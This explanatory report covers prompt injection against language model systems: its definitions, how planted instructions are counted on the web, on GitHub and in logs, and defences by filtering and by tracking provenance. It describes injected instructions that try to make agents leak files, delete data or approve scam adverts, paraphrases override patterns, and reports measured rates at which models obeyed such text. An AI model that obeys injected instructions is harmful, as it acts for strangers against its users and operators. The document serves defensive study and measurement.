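# Measuring prompt-injection attacks on deployed language model systems, and defending by filtering or by tracking provenance

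## What prompt injection is and what a count of it can mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions into text the system will read, such as a chat message, web page, email or code comment, and the system follows them although neither its operator nor its user authorised them. The result may be trivial, such as a chatbot answering in rhyme. It is more serious in an agent, a language model system that can use tools, for example to send email, browse the web or run code.

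The name dates from 12 September 2022. Riley Goodside had just shown on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-3 model would drop a translation task if the sentence for translation contained an order to do something else. The independent developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw a security flaw in this. Companies were already building products on GPT-3 by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a customer typed, and every such product inherited the weakness. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. (Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a summary of a report by the Center for Internet Security, traces research on the attack to 2013, which presumably means some forerunner, since no model of this kind existed then.)

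In Willison's first cases, the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how a stranger can attack a system that retrieves outside text by planting instructions where the system is likely to look. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

### One sequence of tokens

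A deployed system usually gives its model three kinds of text: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the user's request; and whatever the system has fetched to answer that request. The application joins these into one string, and a tokenizer converts the string into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model computes a probable next token from the whole list. Willison pointed out in a May 2023 post, part of his series *Prompt injection* (2025), that any difference between instructions and input, or between text inside and outside quotation marks, ends up flattened into the same list of integers.

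Chat models receive role tags that separate system text, user text and tool output, and AI labs train the models to give these different degrees of authority. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the models learn the ranking in training, with no ordinary code to enforce it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags affect a model's internal representation of a passage's role. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening, the results depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the tags. The average probability that the probes assigned the model's own reasoning to the reasoning role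 was 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the probability of "user" for the same passages was 2%.

That case study covers one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Changing only the style of the injected text also changed the success rate sharply, so the link between confusion and success appears to be causal, at least for the attack they studied.

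Models don't obey everything they read. In one of their agent tests, plain injections on a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one. The missing boundary makes it possible for a model to obey injected text, but training makes this less common. A count of injected texts is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a model obeyed.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

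SQL is the language applications use to query databases. A careless application builds its query by pasting a user's input, such as a username, into a command, so an attacker can type a "username" that contains another command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the username separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a value, not as part of the command.

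Willison at first hoped for the same thing in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model with two such fields already existed, and that text in the data field could still hijack it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-field solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architectures then in use.

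The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) returned to the comparison in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He worried that security staff who know SQL injection will expect the same type of fix. A parameterised query works because a database engine processes commands and values differently. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions to data, or highlighting the data for it, adds the distinction on top of a mechanism that lacks it.

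David C instead proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. Engineers can fix the classical kind of confused deputy, but for language models he advises reducing the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it would do, and perhaps not using a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Both writers argue from how current models are built, and neither proves that no future model could keep two channels apart.

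### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

An injection is direct if the person using the system types it. For example, a customer of a translation service types "print a joke" instead of a sentence to translate, and the service prints a joke.

A prompt injection is indirect if it arrives in content the system reads. In David C's example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the system, and the victim is the recruiter.

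Jailbreaking means trying to bypass a model's safety training. For example, a user might put a request for weapon-making instructions in a fictional scenario to get a chatbot to provide what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking doesn't require text from a third party or an application built on the model.

Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker who slips an instruction into text that people copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. The user enters the instruction but is also the victim, so the attack is closer to indirect injection. A log that records only the input channel will show it as direct.

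There is more disagreement about whether jailbreaking counts as injection, and the answer changes the totals. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text, a test reproduced on the blog page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology places jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison calls a misclassification. According to the vendor Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two catalogues that security teams often use, OWASP's 2025 list of top risks and MITRE ATLAS, also class jailbreaking as a form of injection. Ye and colleagues include only those jailbreaks that imitate a role with more authority.

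A count under the broad definition includes every user who tried to talk a chatbot out of a refusal. These attempts could well make up most of the entries in a public chatbot's logs. Willison's narrower definition, with direct and indirect injection counted separately, is the useful one for finding out whether strangers are attacking a company's email assistant.

### From planting to report

Even with the definition settled, an injected instruction passes through several stages before anyone hears of it, and people count at each of them.

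| Stage | Unit counted | Denominator for a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | One attempt: a placing or sending of an injected instruction | All pages, emails or files examined by the same method |
| Read by a system | One occasion on which a system takes in the text | All occasions on which those systems took in outside content |
| Obeyed (compliance) | One run in which the model follows the instruction | Readings of the injected text |
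| Action completed (compromise) | One action or disclosure that the attacker wanted | Readings or compliances, with the choice stated |
| Harm done | One loss of money, data or service to a person or organisation | Completed actions, or people and organisations exposed |
| Detected | One attempt, run or action that a person or tool noticed | All such events, including those that nobody noticed |
| Reported | One report, or one incident that groups several reports | Detected events, or all compromises |

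An attempt is one act of placing or sending an injection, whether or not any system reads it. The total therefore depends on how the injection is delivered. An injection emailed to 5,000 addresses counts as 5,000 attempts, but the same text on a web page with 5,000 readers counts as one.

An agent can comply with an injected instruction without causing a compromise if it starts the task and fails, perhaps because it lacks the right tool or because the user declines to confirm. When the attacker only wants to change what the assistant says, however, compliance is itself the compromise. For example, Google's threat intelligence teams searched archived web pages up to February 2026 and found text meant to make AI assistants promote one business over its rivals. An assistant that follows such text produces the biased answer the attacker wanted. A study that pools these cases with data theft has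 to define what counts as a successful attack.

Detection can happen at any point in the order. A filter may catch an instruction before any model reads it, or an investigator may find it long after the harm. Detection also has the worst denominator in the table, because nobody can list the events that escaped notice. If a company's detections double, it may have faced more attacks or improved its tools.

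Delayed effects complicate counting as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search and that corrupts its long-term memory, affecting an unrelated session weeks later. In a monthly rate, the reading could fall in March and the action in April. Chu adds that some attacks never produce a discrete event, in which case there is no unit to count. Attacks that copy themselves are also hard to count. In the Morris II demonstration, which Help Net Security recounts, an injected email led an AI email assistant to send more emails containing the same instruction and sensitive information. Each of those emails is both a completed action of one attack and a new attempt in the next.

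Security researchers use a different seven-stage chain, which is easy to confuse with this one. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that what people call prompt injection has grown into something like malware, and that the injection is only the way in. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay of the same title, list the six stages that follow: privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and action on objective. These are steps in the attacker's work, and one intrusion that goes through all of them may contain dozens of compliances and several completed actions. An analyst could record the intrusion as a single attack or record each compliance and action separately.

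A count of prompt injections depends heavily on whether it counts attempts, incidents or reports, as a case from the first week of the attack's recorded history shows. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and Willison saw what he called a "furious wave" of injections against it. The AI Incident Database, which includes his *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) as a report, records this as one incident with four reports. Neither number includes the individual attempts, which an incident database has no reason to count.

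Press accounts sometimes present figures for planted injections as evidence that injections were executed. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint had reported injections "executed against production AI systems". Google's part of that evidence was its scan of archived pages, which can find planted text but cannot establish that any system read or followed it. Google itself wrote of attempts that would manipulate AI systems "if successful".

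### One page and five numbers

Suppose somebody plants an instruction on a single web page, telling any AI agent that reads it to send a private file to an outside address. Over a month, AI systems read the page 10,000 times, and the model follows the instruction in 50 of those readings. In 47 of the 50, nothing leaves the machine, because the agent has no access to files or a network rule blocks the address. In the other three, the agent sends out a file, and one of the three owners notices and reports it.

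A researcher who scans the web finds 1 attack. An AI company that uses its logs to count how many times models read it finds 10,000. An evaluator who checks the models' outputs finds 50, an investigator who looks for stolen files finds 3, and an incident database lists 1. All five counts are correct, but they count different things. Even the two counts of 1 differ, since one is of a page and the other is of a report. Counting harm or detections would require facts that the example doesn't give, such as whether the files held anything of value.

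The rates differ just as much. The models complied in 0.5% of readings. The attack reached its goal in 0.03% of readings, or 6% of compliances, and a third of the completed thefts led to a report. An average can also hide one vulnerable system. If one old assistant accounts for 200 of the readings and all 50 compliances, its compliance rate is 25% and every other system's is zero.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If the attacker copied the page to 99 sites that no system visits, the web scan's count would rise a hundredfold next month, though nothing else had changed. Readings would double if people used AI assistants twice as much, even if the attacker did nothing, and compliances and thefts would probably rise too.

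### Inspecting text and restricting its influence

Defences act at different points in this chain. A filter inspects text and blocks, flags or cleans anything that looks like an injection. It has to tell hostile text from harmless text, and David C warns that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Provenance tracking records which sources a piece of data came from or was influenced by, and ordinary code then restricts what data from a given source may affect, such as who receives an email or which command runs. This works without recognising the attack. David C emphasises such constraints more than keeping bad text away from the model. In the recruiter's case, a filter would search the CV for the hidden line and might miss it. Provenance rules could let the CV affect only that candidate's score, so the hidden line could not cause the other applicants' files to be sent out, but it could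 still manipulate the score.

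## Counting injected instructions on the public web

The public web is the easiest place to look for planted instructions, because anyone can download a large sample of it. The Common Crawl archive publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages about once a month. Scanning a snapshot can count attempted injections but can't show whether any of them worked.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count so far. Google's scan, published in April 2026, used the same archive, and two security companies have described cases they came across in their own monitoring.

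### From 1.2 billion URLs to 12,075 instances

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion distinct URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They assigned the files in rotation to 50 parallel workers and stopped each worker at 25 million URLs. The sample isn't formally random, but it has no obvious bias towards pages with injections.

The researchers searched for phrases because running a machine-learning detector over a billion pages would have cost too much. They gathered known injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, and picked out recurring patterns, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions or to take on a new role. They then substituted other verbs and nouns into these patterns to produce 3,963 indicator phrases. The Aho–Corasick string-matching algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in one pass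 over a document, returned 27,860 matches.

Many of those matches were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. To exclude them, the researchers recorded each match's position in the page's code and 1,000 characters of context, then grouped matches that shared these features. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 grouped matches to learn what harmless ones look like, and gave the same labels to others with the same structure. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then reviewed any unresolved matches one by one. They kept a match only if the text instructed an AI system, rather than describing or quoting such an instruction. Two reviewers divided the candidates, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each reviewer's share.

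Of the 27,860 phrase matches, 12,075 (43%) were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million and 11 hosts per million. Phrase matching was even less accurate by host, since 714 of the 999 hosts it flagged had no injections.

The paper's headline total is larger, at 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. The extra 3,312 instances come from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched both for the indicator phrases, so almost every result was a real injection, but the number of pages searched is unknown. These instances are useful as examples but shouldn't be used to calculate a rate. Dividing all 2,042 hosts by Common Crawl's 24.8 million gives 82 per million, which is about seven times too high.

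HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. When validating matches, the team accepted every match in a header as real without inspecting it, because such phrases have no place in a standard header. That seems reasonable, but headers hold 7,887 of the 15,387 instances, so a rule rather than a human reader confirmed just over half of the total.

### Instances, pages and hosts

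Many of the injections differ only in a number or a noun. When Khodayari and colleagues grouped those with nearly the same words, they got 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all instances and 144 occur once. The six most frequent, from all three data sources together, are these:

| What the template tells an AI system to do | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
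| Tell a story on a given subject | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to a particular website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed string without end | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial on a given subject | 998 | 856 | 12 |

The story template ranks second by number of instances but appears on very few hosts. The fixed string ranks fifth by instances but first by hosts, appearing on half of all the affected hosts in the study. If two site owners cleaned up their pages, 1,463 instances would disappear.

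Host counts can also mislead. At least 733 of the 1,018 hosts with the fixed string must come from Censys or Shodan, since Common Crawl had only 285 affected hosts in total. In the study, 1,017 hosts send a non-standard header called X-LLM, and these are probably the same machines that have the fixed string. One company's default server settings could explain them as well as a thousand separate decisions could.

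Instances are similarly concentrated on some hosts, which the averages obscure. Common Crawl's affected hosts have an average of 42 instances each, but across all three sources 68% of hosts have one, and the largest has 2,180. On job boards and marketplaces, one common practice or one seller can put instances in hundreds of similar listings. The site's own content contains 78% of the instances, and most of the rest are in material that outsiders placed on a platform.

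The right unit to count depends on the question. Hosts are the closest available proxy for how many site operators publish injected instructions, and pages are better for estimating how often a crawler will encounter them. Someone writing detection rules will care most about templates.

### What the planted text asks for

Only 13 of the 15,387 instances are meant to extract data. Nine of them target the system prompt and four target secrets such as access keys. Another 4,093 are meant to protect content or personal information from automated reuse, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots. To expose bots, for example, a job advert might include an instruction for any AI writing an application to begin with a giveaway phrase. Another 1,521 promote a product, a source or a person, including 48 that recommend a job candidate.

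The largest group, with 8,894 instances, consists of instructions meant to disrupt the AI system, almost always by making it produce garbage output. One instance can have several labels, so these figures, which total 20,249 across the six main categories, can't be read as shares of a whole.

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive. But one of their examples of content protection also instructs the AI to return random numbers, and follows this with a mock licence that penalises anyone who trains a model on the site. A site owner who wants to disrupt scrapers presumably sees himself as defending the site, so any claim that most injections on the web are attacks would depend on how one interprets that motive.

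About 70% of the instances were in headers, code comments, structured data for search engines, or page metadata, which browsers don't display. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, which the team loaded in a browser in January 2026. In 2,703 cases the page hid the text, for example by matching its colour to the background or placing another element on top. Only 236 instances were visible, and most of the remaining instances were no longer on the page.

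Placement also limits which systems can read an injection. If a system passes only a page's extracted text to its model, the model never receives the headers, so many AI readers would miss the half of the instances placed there. A crawler that processes raw server responses would still read them.

### How long the text stays up

To measure how long injections stay on a page, Khodayari and colleagues looked up the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which had older copies of 89–95% of them. The injection was already there in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier.

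The figures look back from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they don't show that two thirds of injections survive for a year. The sample misses any injection planted in 2024 and deleted the next summer. If twice as many pages had carried an injection in October 2024 as the sample shows, and half of them had dropped it within the year, the figure would still be 66%.

The browser check in January 2026 comes closer to measuring how long injected instructions stay online. After roughly three months, 1,583 (34%) of the 4,608 instances in page elements had disappeared. Some disappeared because a listing expired or a form changed. In other cases, the site may have shown automated browsers a different page, so the researchers reloaded pages by hand in a normal browser to check. Headers may well last longer, since an administrator sets them once for a whole server, but the January check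 didn't cover them.

### Whether models obey it

The same team tested the injections on models. They removed duplicate prompts, drew 100 from the rest, and took one page for each. Then they asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked each output by hand to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of the request for a summary.

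| Format given to the model | Complied | Failed with an error | Complied, errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Full HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Models complied in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is the most dangerous format because it removes the evidence that an instruction was hidden. HTML includes the markup that hides the instruction, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence.

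Most errors occurred because the page exceeded the model's context window, the maximum input it can take. The researchers warn against reading the low rates for HTML and raw responses as resistance, since a trial that produced no summary did not test whether the model would follow the injected instruction. That is true of the failed trials, but the rates in the last column, which excludes errors, are close to those in the first. The errors therefore explain little of the gap between formats, unless the longest pages were also unusually persuasive.

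Small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of trials overall and 8.0% of those with plain text. The overall rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4. The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the small ones. In six trials, a model recognised the injection but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

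These rates can't be multiplied by the number of injections on the web to estimate how many succeed. The sample gave each distinct prompt the same chance of selection, whether it appeared on one page or on thousands. Stripping a page to plain text can also delete an instruction in a header or comment, so some of those trials may have contained no injected instruction. The models also had no tools, so the trials measured only whether they followed the instructions, not whether an attack would compromise a deployed system.

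### Google's 32% rise

Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether the text fitted the surrounding document, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, typically research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Similarly, 57% of the matches in the academic scan were false.

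Much of what survived was unserious or defensive. Some instructions were meant to change an assistant's tone as a joke, and some were meant to add context to AI summaries, which Google regards as benign. Others were meant to keep AI readers out, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts at data theft and some commands to delete files, and thought most of these came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques researchers had published in 2025. The low sophistication is consistent with the 13 extraction attempts among 15,387 instances.

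Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no count for either month, so the increase is hard to interpret.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the scan found 50 malicious pages in November and 66 in February, a rise of 32%. If the pages appeared independently, a standard 95% interval for the underlying change would run from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 91%, so the data would be compatible with no growth. If the scan had instead found 5,000 pages and then 6,600, the interval would run from a rise of about 27% to a rise of about 37%, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

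However, pages don't appear independently. If one prankster copied his text to 16 more pages of his own site, the count would rise from 50 to 66 without any more people planting such text. Even the larger counts could come from a few hosts, as the template table suggests.

The rise could also reflect a larger archive. Google says a monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages. If November's had 2 billion and February's had 2.64 billion, the rate would be 25 malicious pages per billion in both months, and the whole rise would come from the bigger crawl. Google may have adjusted for this, but it doesn't say so in its post.

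It's also unclear which injections the 32% rise covers. Google's headings use "malicious" only for data theft and destruction, of which it found few. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also counts search manipulation and some deterrence as malicious, and calls the rise a "sharp uptick". If the figure follows Google's narrower usage, the rise probably started from a small base, and the invented example with 50 pages may be more realistic than the one with 5,000.

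### Cases from security companies

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in 2026. It describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring, along with a more elaborate one from December 2025. In that case, a page with a scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 hidden injection attempts, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed instance of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

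For Forcepoint's shorter list, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani searched live sites for four trigger phrases and analysed ten of the results. These include an attempted PayPal payment of $5,000 and a command to delete what looks like a backup directory.

This is case-finding, in which the analysts look for examples and pick the ones worth describing. The cases are good evidence that a type of attempt exists, and the advertisement shows that at least one scammer put real work into it. But neither company gives the number of pages it examined, so the cases can't be used to calculate a rate. The two lists also can't be added together, because the $5,000 payment page appears in both.

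Unit 42's percentages differ from the academic scan's. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the intents Unit 42 recorded, while Khodayari and colleagues put 157 instances, or 1%, in their nearest category, injected commands. Unit 42 classes 37.8% of its delivery methods as visible text, but only 1.5% of the academic team's instances were visible on the page. These differences could arise even if the web did not change between the two studies, because a security company's monitoring is probably skewed towards suspicious sites and a large share of the academic total comes from headers. Without Unit 42's totals, nobody can work out how much of the difference comes from selection and how much from definitions.

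The companies also rank cases by what the text tells an AI to do. One of Unit 42's "critical" cases is a hidden line telling the AI to delete its database, but there is no sign that any AI system obeyed or had a database to delete. Sewani files one page under theft of API keys, but the page also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the thing players search for in hacking contests, so it may have been a puzzle.

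Sewani argues that shared templates across several sites suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found far more sharing, but say their data show no coordination. People copy jokes and anti-scraping text from one another, so reuse alone can't show whether the injections are coordinated.

The two approaches can produce very different counts, as one of Forcepoint's cases may show. Sewani describes a site with invisible instructions for AI systems to send users there and then stop. The third template in the table above has the same structure and occurs 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. The academic team withheld site names, so it is a guess that the two sites are the same. If they are, one case in Forcepoint's list accounts for 8% of the instances in the other study.

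### What the scans miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, and one important reason is cloaking, or serving different pages to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a website could use cloaking to show a version of itself only to AI agents. The server may check the name that a visitor's software sends, or compare the visitor's network address with a list. It may also test whether the visitor runs JavaScript, since some crawlers don't. A site that detects Common Crawl's crawler can send it a clean page and send the injection only to a shopping agent.

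Cloaking probably distorts the mix of injections as well as the total. A thief who hopes to avoid security researchers has a reason to hide his text from an archive, while a blogger who wants to annoy scrapers does not. The attempts most worth counting are therefore the most likely to be missing, so both Common Crawl scans may understate how sophisticated injections are. A scan of stored source code can also miss an injection that a script assembles after the page loads, as in the glasses advertisement, because the stored code may contain only the encoded pieces.

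Common Crawl also skips sites that require logins or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study, but doesn't appear to have published one yet. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published study, classifies 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social platform whose members are mostly AI agents, so its results are a poor substitute for data from LinkedIn or Facebook.

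Public scans cannot reach private email. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test for Forcepoint in which an injection hidden in messages hijacked an unprotected AI summariser every time. The test shows that such attacks can work, at least against a system with no defences, but counting them would require access to mailboxes or to a mail provider's logs.

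A text search also can't find words inside an image, which matters for agents that work from screenshots. Phrase lists miss new wording, indirect suggestion, text disguised with invisible characters or lookalike letters, and text in most other languages. The glasses advertisement, for example, repeated its demand in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. The number of injections that never matched remains unknown. It can't be worked out from the 43% of matches that proved real, because that figure only measures how many matches were false.

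Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, later scanned GitHub, where programmers share code and AI agents now read bug reports and proposed changes. They first searched a month of posts for 3,721 phrases. After some automatic filtering, 123 candidates remained, but 116 were false positives, a far higher rate than on the open web, because programmers discuss prompt injection so much. So they searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent, used two language models to pick out the text addressed to AI, and reviewed every remaining item by hand.

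A search of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments found 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI, or 16 per million. The study compares this with "roughly 13 per million pages" on the open web, which seems to come from dividing all 15,387 instances by the number of Common Crawl URLs. Counting only the instances from Common Crawl gives 10 per million. Of the 2,281 pieces of hidden text, two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. The method can't detect injections in visible text.

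Nakibly and Babo also give a denominator, which Google's 32% figure lacks. They collected every new public bug report and proposed change on GitHub from June to September 2026. Their findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million items over the four months, so GitHub's 55% growth can't explain the increase. The increase doesn't necessarily reflect more attacks, since projects' notes to their own agents grew fivefold over the same period.

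## Counting attempts and incidents in logs and databases

Unlike web scans, a company's logs can show what its system did after reading an injection. They can also cover private email and documents. Public databases cover many companies, but they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to publish.

### What a log has to contain

An operator who wants a rate needs a record of everything the system read, harmless items included. A tool that stores only the items it flagged leaves the operator without a denominator. For each item, the log also needs these fields:

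| What to record | Why a count needs it |
|---|---|
| Source of the text | Separates direct from indirect injection |
| Detector version and settings | Shows whether a rise in flags followed an update |
| Model's response | Shows whether the model complied |
| Tool calls, with their contents | Show what the agent tried to do |
| Outcome of each call | Separates completed actions from blocked or failed ones |
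| Whether the traffic was a test | Keeps the company's own attacks out of the total |

The source field should record who wrote the text as well as the channel it came through. Otherwise, a stranger's instruction that a user pastes in will look like a direct injection. An identifier for each message or page also helps, so that an attempt is counted once even if an agent opens the same email five times.

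A rise in flags over time may only reflect a new, more sensitive version of the detector. An operator who keeps the scanned text can run the new version on text from earlier months, so that all the counts come from the same version. But that text includes customers' email, and privacy rules may require the operator to delete it.

A company's own tests can far outnumber the real attacks in its logs. Security staff run scanners such as NVIDIA's garak, which sends a model a large set of known attacks, and outside researchers may do the same without asking. Suppose 20 real injections arrive in a month and staff send 500 test injections. A detector that catches 95% of both finds 19 real attacks and 475 tests, so 96% of its correct detections are the company's own tests.

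Staff should mark tests when they send them, because a good test is hard to tell from an attack afterwards. The marked tests also let the operator estimate what share of known attacks the detector catches. If it catches 475 of 500 tests, the estimate is 95%.

### When almost every document is harmless

A detector's sensitivity is the share of injections that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless documents that it doesn't flag, so a specificity of 0.999 means a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that contain an injection. Because precision also depends on how common injections are, a detector with very high sensitivity and specificity can still have very low precision when injections are rare.

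When attacks are rare enough, even a detector with a tiny error rate on harmless text flags more harmless documents than attacks. This is called the base-rate problem. Suppose a mail provider runs a detector with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.999 over 1,000,000 documents, of which 20 carry an injection. The detector flags 19 of the 20, along with 0.1% of the 999,980 harmless documents, or about 1,000. Only 19 of the roughly 1,019 flagged documents carry an injection, so the precision is 1.9%. If the provider reports every flag as an attack, it overstates the number of attacks about fiftyfold.

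A provider that knows its detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct for the errors. The flagged share is made up of the injections the detector caught and its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

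Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, the flagged share is 0.00101898. Adding the specificity and subtracting 1 leaves 0.00001898, and dividing by 0.949 gives 0.00002, or 20 documents in a million.

The correction works here only because the assumed specificity is exactly right. The next table shows what happens if the provider assumes a specificity of 0.999 and the true value is slightly different. Every row has 20 real injections.

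| True specificity | Documents flagged | Corrected estimate, assuming 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9991 | 919 | −85 |
| 0.9990 | 1,019 | 20 |
| 0.9989 | 1,119 | 125 |

An error of 0.0001 in the specificity raises the estimate from 20 attacks to 125 or makes it negative. To get within 10 of the true figure with 95% confidence, the provider would have to measure specificity on about 43 million documents known to be harmless. Even if the provider knew the specificity exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms among a million documents could move the estimate by about 65 in either direction.

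The formula works much better when attacks are common. Suppose 200,000 of the million documents carried an injection, as might happen on a website that invites visitors to trick a chatbot. The same mistake about specificity would raise the estimate only from 200,000 to 200,084.

For rare attacks, it's better to read the flagged documents, as researchers did for many of the matches in the web and GitHub scans. At two minutes each, 1,019 documents take about 34 hours. A reviewer who finds the 19 real injections among them can divide by the sensitivity, 0.95, to estimate a total of 20 without knowing the specificity.

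The detector's sensitivity has to come from tests with known attacks, because the roughly 999,000 unflagged documents contain only one injection, and a random sample of 10,000 would miss it 99 times out of 100. But real attackers may use wording that the tests lack. If the detector catches only half of their injections, the reviewer will find 10 and estimate a total of 11.

Outsiders need the same information, plus the total number of pages examined, to correct a published figure for false alarms. Unit 42 does not report that total.

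A honeypot, which is a decoy system with no real users, reduces the base-rate problem because nobody has an ordinary reason to contact it, but researchers who probe the whole internet will still do so. If a decoy chatbot receives 1,000 injections in a month and 900 come from three research groups, at most 100 are hostile. The operator should publish the count before and after removing known researchers, along with the rule for recognising them. Decoys also tend to miss attackers who choose specific victims, so a honeypot mostly measures indiscriminate attacks.

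### Who reports to the public databases

Vulnerability databases list flaws in products. The best-known entries are CVE records, which give each publicly disclosed flaw a number. Researchers usually find the flaw, and the software maker or a coordinating body issues the number. A record may describe a flaw that nobody has exploited or one used in thousands of thefts. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE number although Microsoft knew of no customer harmed by it. But a provider that fixes a flaw on its own servers may never request a number, since its customers have nothing to install.

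The AI Incident Database records harmful events that involve AI. Members of the public submit reports, mostly press articles, and editors group them into incidents. Because the database relies on press coverage, it will probably include a chatbot failure that publicly embarrasses the chatbot's owner, but it will not include a theft from a company's mailbox unless a journalist hears of it.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It includes case studies from companies and researchers, some of which describe exercises rather than crimes. The catalogue is useful for learning how attacks work, but the number of case studies doesn't indicate how often attacks happen.

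A public dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* merges these sources with security advisories, academic papers and company blogs. Its definition of an incident covers real breaches, disclosed vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and findings by red teams, who attack systems to test them. It also has one entry for each probe in garak and one for each plugin or strategy in promptfoo, another testing tool. A scanner can therefore inflate the counts in both a company's log and the public record without any attacker being involved.

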